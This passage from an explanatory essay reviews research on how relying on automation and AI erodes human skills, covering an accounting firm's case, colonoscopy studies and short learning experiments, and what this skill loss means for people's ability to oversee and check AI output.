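A reinforcing loop does not always take over. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, people copy others who do better, and losing skill makes AI more attractive. But AI-assisted work also loses value as more people produce similar things. A population can get stuck in heavy AI use only if the effect of skill loss is sufficiently stronger than this loss of value. In one such example, where unaided work at full skill is worth 1, most people switch to AI when its basic benefit reaches about 0.93, but they do not switch back until it falls to about 0.33. Originality matters little in a tax report, so accountants would need something else to counter the loop, such as enforced training.

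Neither model includes complacency. In both, lack of practice alone erodes skill, even if people know exactly what is happening to them. This is a serious alternative to the AccComp team's explanation, because the accountants stopped practising and became complacent at the same time. It also fits the accountants' improvement once they had to do the work themselves. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, if delegation stays at zero, skill climbs back towards the maximum from any starting level above zero.

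### What the model adds and how it could fail

Earlier theories, such as technology dominance, mostly described how reliance leads to a loss of expertise. The AccComp model adds that this loss leads to further reliance, and it includes the managers' role. This helps explain why nobody intervened at AccComp, since managers took good results as a sign that the staff's skills were sound as well as the reports. The model also changes the remedy, because the team concluded that the best place to act is mindful conduction, so a firm can keep its software if it also keeps people attentive.

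That advice depends on whether attention can preserve a skill without hands-on practice. The team counts supervising the software as a form of activity awareness, but doesn't test whether supervision maintains the ability to do the task. If attentive supervisors lost their skills as quickly as complacent ones, this would count against the central role of complacency and suggest that people need regular practice. It would also count against the model if long-term users of very reliable software kept their skills as well as users of less reliable software with similar tasks and training. And if people whose skills had declined did not then rely on the software more, the supposed loops would be one-way effects.

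Evidence that skills had held up at some firm would not refute the theory, because a defender could say that the mindfulness loop had been stronger there. Researchers would have to measure reliance, attention and unaided skill separately and repeatedly. To do part of this, Huang and Vishnoi propose recording how many tasks people delegate and having them do some randomly chosen tasks without the system.

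## What measured skill loss among AI users means for human oversight

Organisations often let software do a task and hold a person responsible for checking the result. The check is only useful if that person can recognise errors, and people who rely on the software get less practice at this. AccComp's accountants remained legally responsible for reports they no longer understood well enough to check. Anyone who oversees an AI system could end up in the same position.

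Asatiani and colleagues described the problem in 2019 as a split between executing a task and controlling it. They recommended that software execute the task while people keep control, which means knowing the steps, maintaining their skills and being able to verify the output. FAMSyst had also taken over much of the control. The team also recommended that software and its supervisors use the same representations of information, so that people can follow a process they no longer carry out.

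The AccComp researchers did not test anyone's skills. Other researchers have since measured what people can do without AI after using it, though mostly over minutes or months rather than years.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the centres switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

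Before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Other changes could explain the fall in detection, however. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients were examined. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest. This may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

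The examinations with AI raise a further doubt, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of examinations before they had the software. One possible reason is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues concluded instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using it had already made the doctors worse at working without it.

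Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025). Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggested that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when software takes over one part. They considered this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. Three of the study's authors, replying to this and other letters, called their work hypothesis-generating.

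Even if AI caused the fall, doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without AI. That would be closer to complacency than lost knowledge, and it might pass quickly.

A Norwegian trial is consistent with this. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last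 periods once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

The Norwegian researchers measured doctors' performance after the software had been removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days when they were measured. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggested that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But their trial could have missed a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last periods, which could have hidden a decline, and some did few examinations at the end.

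*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. That is too little to establish that AI erodes doctors' skills.

### Experiments on learning and practice

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, but so far they have been short. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial that came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two tasks with a code library that was new to all of them. All the programmers could search the web, and half could also ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

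According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is a skill people need to supervise AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned this skill by running into errors and fixing them. The median programmer in that group encountered three errors, compared with one for the median AI user.

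The participants in this trial, like Amy at AccComp and unlike Sue, were learning something new. The trial measured how well they learned it, so it provides no evidence about the loss of an existing skill.

Twelve of the AI users learned well. They asked the assistant about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote, and the three small groups Shen and Tamkin divided them into averaged between 65% and 86%. Another twelve mostly had the assistant write or repair the code, and their groups averaged between 24% and 39%. But the participants chose how to use the AI, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out. The more capable or curious ones may simply have asked better questions.

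Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested skills that most adults already have. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments on fractions or reading comprehension. Some had an AI assistant with access to the answers. After 10 to 15 minutes the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. Participants could skip a problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

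| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying answers. In the second experiment, they instead used a test given before the practice problems. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

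Fifteen minutes is too short for people to forget fractions, so the gap must have other causes. Part of it may be practice that the AI users missed, since the control group had just worked on 11 or 12 problems. Lower effort may explain another part. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% of those who had asked for hints or clarifications. Those who had asked for answers also did worse than in their own earlier test, while the control group's score hardly changed. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

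At least one experiment had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that people who studied with AI did better on a test taken without it. A week later they still had a gain, about a quarter of what a study session without AI achieved. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* adds that the gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the AI write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the AI.

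These experiments leave little doubt that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it than they would without it. They also suggest that how much people learn depends heavily on whether they ask the AI for answers or explanations. None of the experiments shows a professional losing an established skill over years, which is what Sue and John described.

### New skills and acceptable losses

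People may also gain skills from working with AI. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) reviewed earlier studies and found that deskilling, or a levelling of ability between workers, was common. But it argues that workers can develop new skills in writing prompts and in evaluating and editing the system's output.

The most important skill for oversight is evaluating the AI's output, which is hard to separate from the skill of doing the work oneself. Ruissalo told Athow that both writing a good prompt and judging the answer require competence in the subject, such as accounting. An accountant who has become good at prompting but no longer knows the tax rules cannot check the AI's report.

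For *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation*, Oviedo-Trespalacios, Laksanadjaja and Torkamaan (2026) interviewed 38 knowledge workers in the Netherlands. Participants described skills that improved, stayed the same, declined, or became more or less important, and the same person often described more than one of these outcomes. About 70% described situations in which their skills had stayed the same. One participant minded losing a skill to AI no more than losing neat handwriting. About 80% expected that AI could harm professional skills over time, but few considered themselves too dependent on it.

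The interviews show how people see their own skills, which may differ from what they can do. Some of the reported stability would also count as erosion under Rinta-Kahila's definition, because participants had missed chances to develop. One had let AI draft a text in an unfamiliar style and said they had lost no skill but had learned nothing new either. Another learned less from colleagues, who made fewer comments because AI had improved the drafts. Missed chances like these are easier to overlook than forgetting something.

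### From rule-based software to current AI

Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American in June 2026 (*Is AI ruining our skills?*) that generative AI is the first technology to automate various faculties of thinking and interpretation. He worries that future programmers, accountants and lawyers may lack foundations if AI does the basic tasks that beginners used to learn from. Older software did some of this too, since Asatiani and colleagues noted that FAMSyst automated steps that usually need some interpretation. The larger difference is that FAMSyst took over one task, while a language model can also summarise the tax law, draft the report and review it, so a user can hand over both the work and the checking.

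FAMSyst followed fixed rules, so the accountants could reconstruct some of its calculations from old reports. A language model has no comparable rules to recover, and its behaviour can change when the vendor replaces it. Ruissalo gave the example of OpenAI moving its users from GPT-4 models to GPT-5. A prompt that had worked for a long time might then stop working, and a complacent user might not notice.

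Generative AI has only some of the reliability that led people to stop checking FAMSyst. It can produce convincing answers that are partly invented, which gives users a reason to stay alert. Some of the Dutch workers said that distrust made them check more and learn more, and one described having to solve a problem independently because ChatGPT had got it wrong. But convincing errors also take more skill to detect. As AI systems make fewer of them, users will have less reason to check, and their situation will be more like AccComp's.

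FAMSyst could also show the steps behind a figure, while the software in the Polish study only marked a spot on the screen. A language model will explain almost anything on request and answer further questions, so it is much better for someone who wants to learn. It is less useful for checking how the system reached its answer, because it generates the explanation as text, which may not match the process that produced the answer.

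The AccComp case applies best to AI that people use for the same task over a long time and that is reliable enough for them to stop checking it. It applies less well to occasional use of a chatbot that often makes mistakes.

### Vigilance and enforced practice

In 2024 Rinta-Kahila told Digital Nation that "the train has gone", meaning that society already relies on technology and will continue to. He therefore asks when reliance is appropriate and which skills to keep, and does not advise people to avoid AI. His example was pilots, who fly highly automated aircraft but must be able to take over.

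Rinta-Kahila's advice to users follows the three facets of mindful conduction. In his article for general readers, he told them to pay attention to what the system does, keep their knowledge current and assess the results even when they look satisfactory. A driver with a navigation app, for example, could study the map beforehand, watch the road signs and later consider whether the route was a good one. In 2026 he added that people should notice how much they hand over to AI, understand its limits and stay "mindfully vigilant".

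This is sensible advice for people who already worry about losing a skill, but complacent people do not. AccComp's accountants could look up how FAMSyst worked and attend courses, but saw no reason to. AI users may misjudge their own ability in the same way. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a board game with AI help did not reliably do better than others once they played alone, but they rated their success more highly. Rinta-Kahila also mentioned early evidence that people who understand AI rely on it less, but knowing how a language model works does not teach them a subject such as tax law.

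Employers can instead require practice. Penttinen and Ruissalo proposed control points at which employees must show that they understand what the system did, workshops on unusual cases, training without automation, and audits in which people justify the system's outputs. These measures do not depend on users noticing a problem. AccComp's experience gives them some support. Optional courses did little while FAMSyst was running, and skills improved after the firm made training mandatory. But by then the accountants were also doing the work by hand every day, so the training may not have caused the improvement.

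Some of these measures are easy to evade because a language model can write a justification for almost any output. A test taken without the software is harder to evade. Van de Sande and colleagues recommended regular practice with AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. These records would be especially valuable because they would reveal a loss of skill that nobody notices while the software works.

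Time without AI may not be enough, though. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it. If AI caused the drop in their detection rate, this unaided practice did not prevent it. Practice might work better if someone told the doctors what they had missed, but Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution yet.

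Developers could also change the AI itself. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that users handed less over to AI assistants when they received feedback that made them reflect on their own thinking. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and others (2025) in which help from GPT-4 during mathematics practice harmed school pupils' later unaided work, while a version designed as a tutor did less harm. Liu and colleagues expect measures aimed at users to help only a little, because an AI that answers everything instantly is a constant temptation. But an employer who wants finished work quickly may have little interest in an assistant that withholds answers, so this remedy suits schools better than offices.

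### Whether people still need the skill

All these measures take time, which would be wasted if AI made the skill obsolete. Penttinen described the case for automating everything possible so that people can turn to more valuable work. That case gets stronger as AI improves. Once a system outperforms experts and is always available, people's ability to work without it matters much less, and a human check may add delay and new errors.

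Rinta-Kahila says people should stay competent, especially when they are legally accountable for the outcome. Legal accountability gives an accountant a strong personal reason to understand a tax report, but it does not show that the accountant's check improves the report. If the check does not improve it, lawmakers could move the liability to the vendor or require independent tests of the software. Until they do, an employer who lets the skill disappear leaves staff responsible for errors they cannot detect.

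Dependence on the vendor is a stronger reason to keep some expertise. A vendor can change or withdraw a system, and a customer's own managers can drop it, as AccComp's did. A second supplier would help if one system became unavailable, but someone would still have to know what the replacement must do. AccComp's accountants did not know this. Penttinen also argued that people gain insight into a business by working through its details, so those who skip the details may also be worse at the more valuable work.

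Neither reason requires everyone to keep every skill. Shen and Tamkin expect that, as programmers use AI more, remembering the exact form of commands will matter less than designing whole systems. But they consider debugging crucial for detecting errors in AI-written code. Their participants seem to have learned debugging by writing code and making mistakes, so a firm that wants people who can check AI's work may still have to let beginners write some of the code themselves. It also needs more than one person who can check the work, as AccComp found when its key user left.
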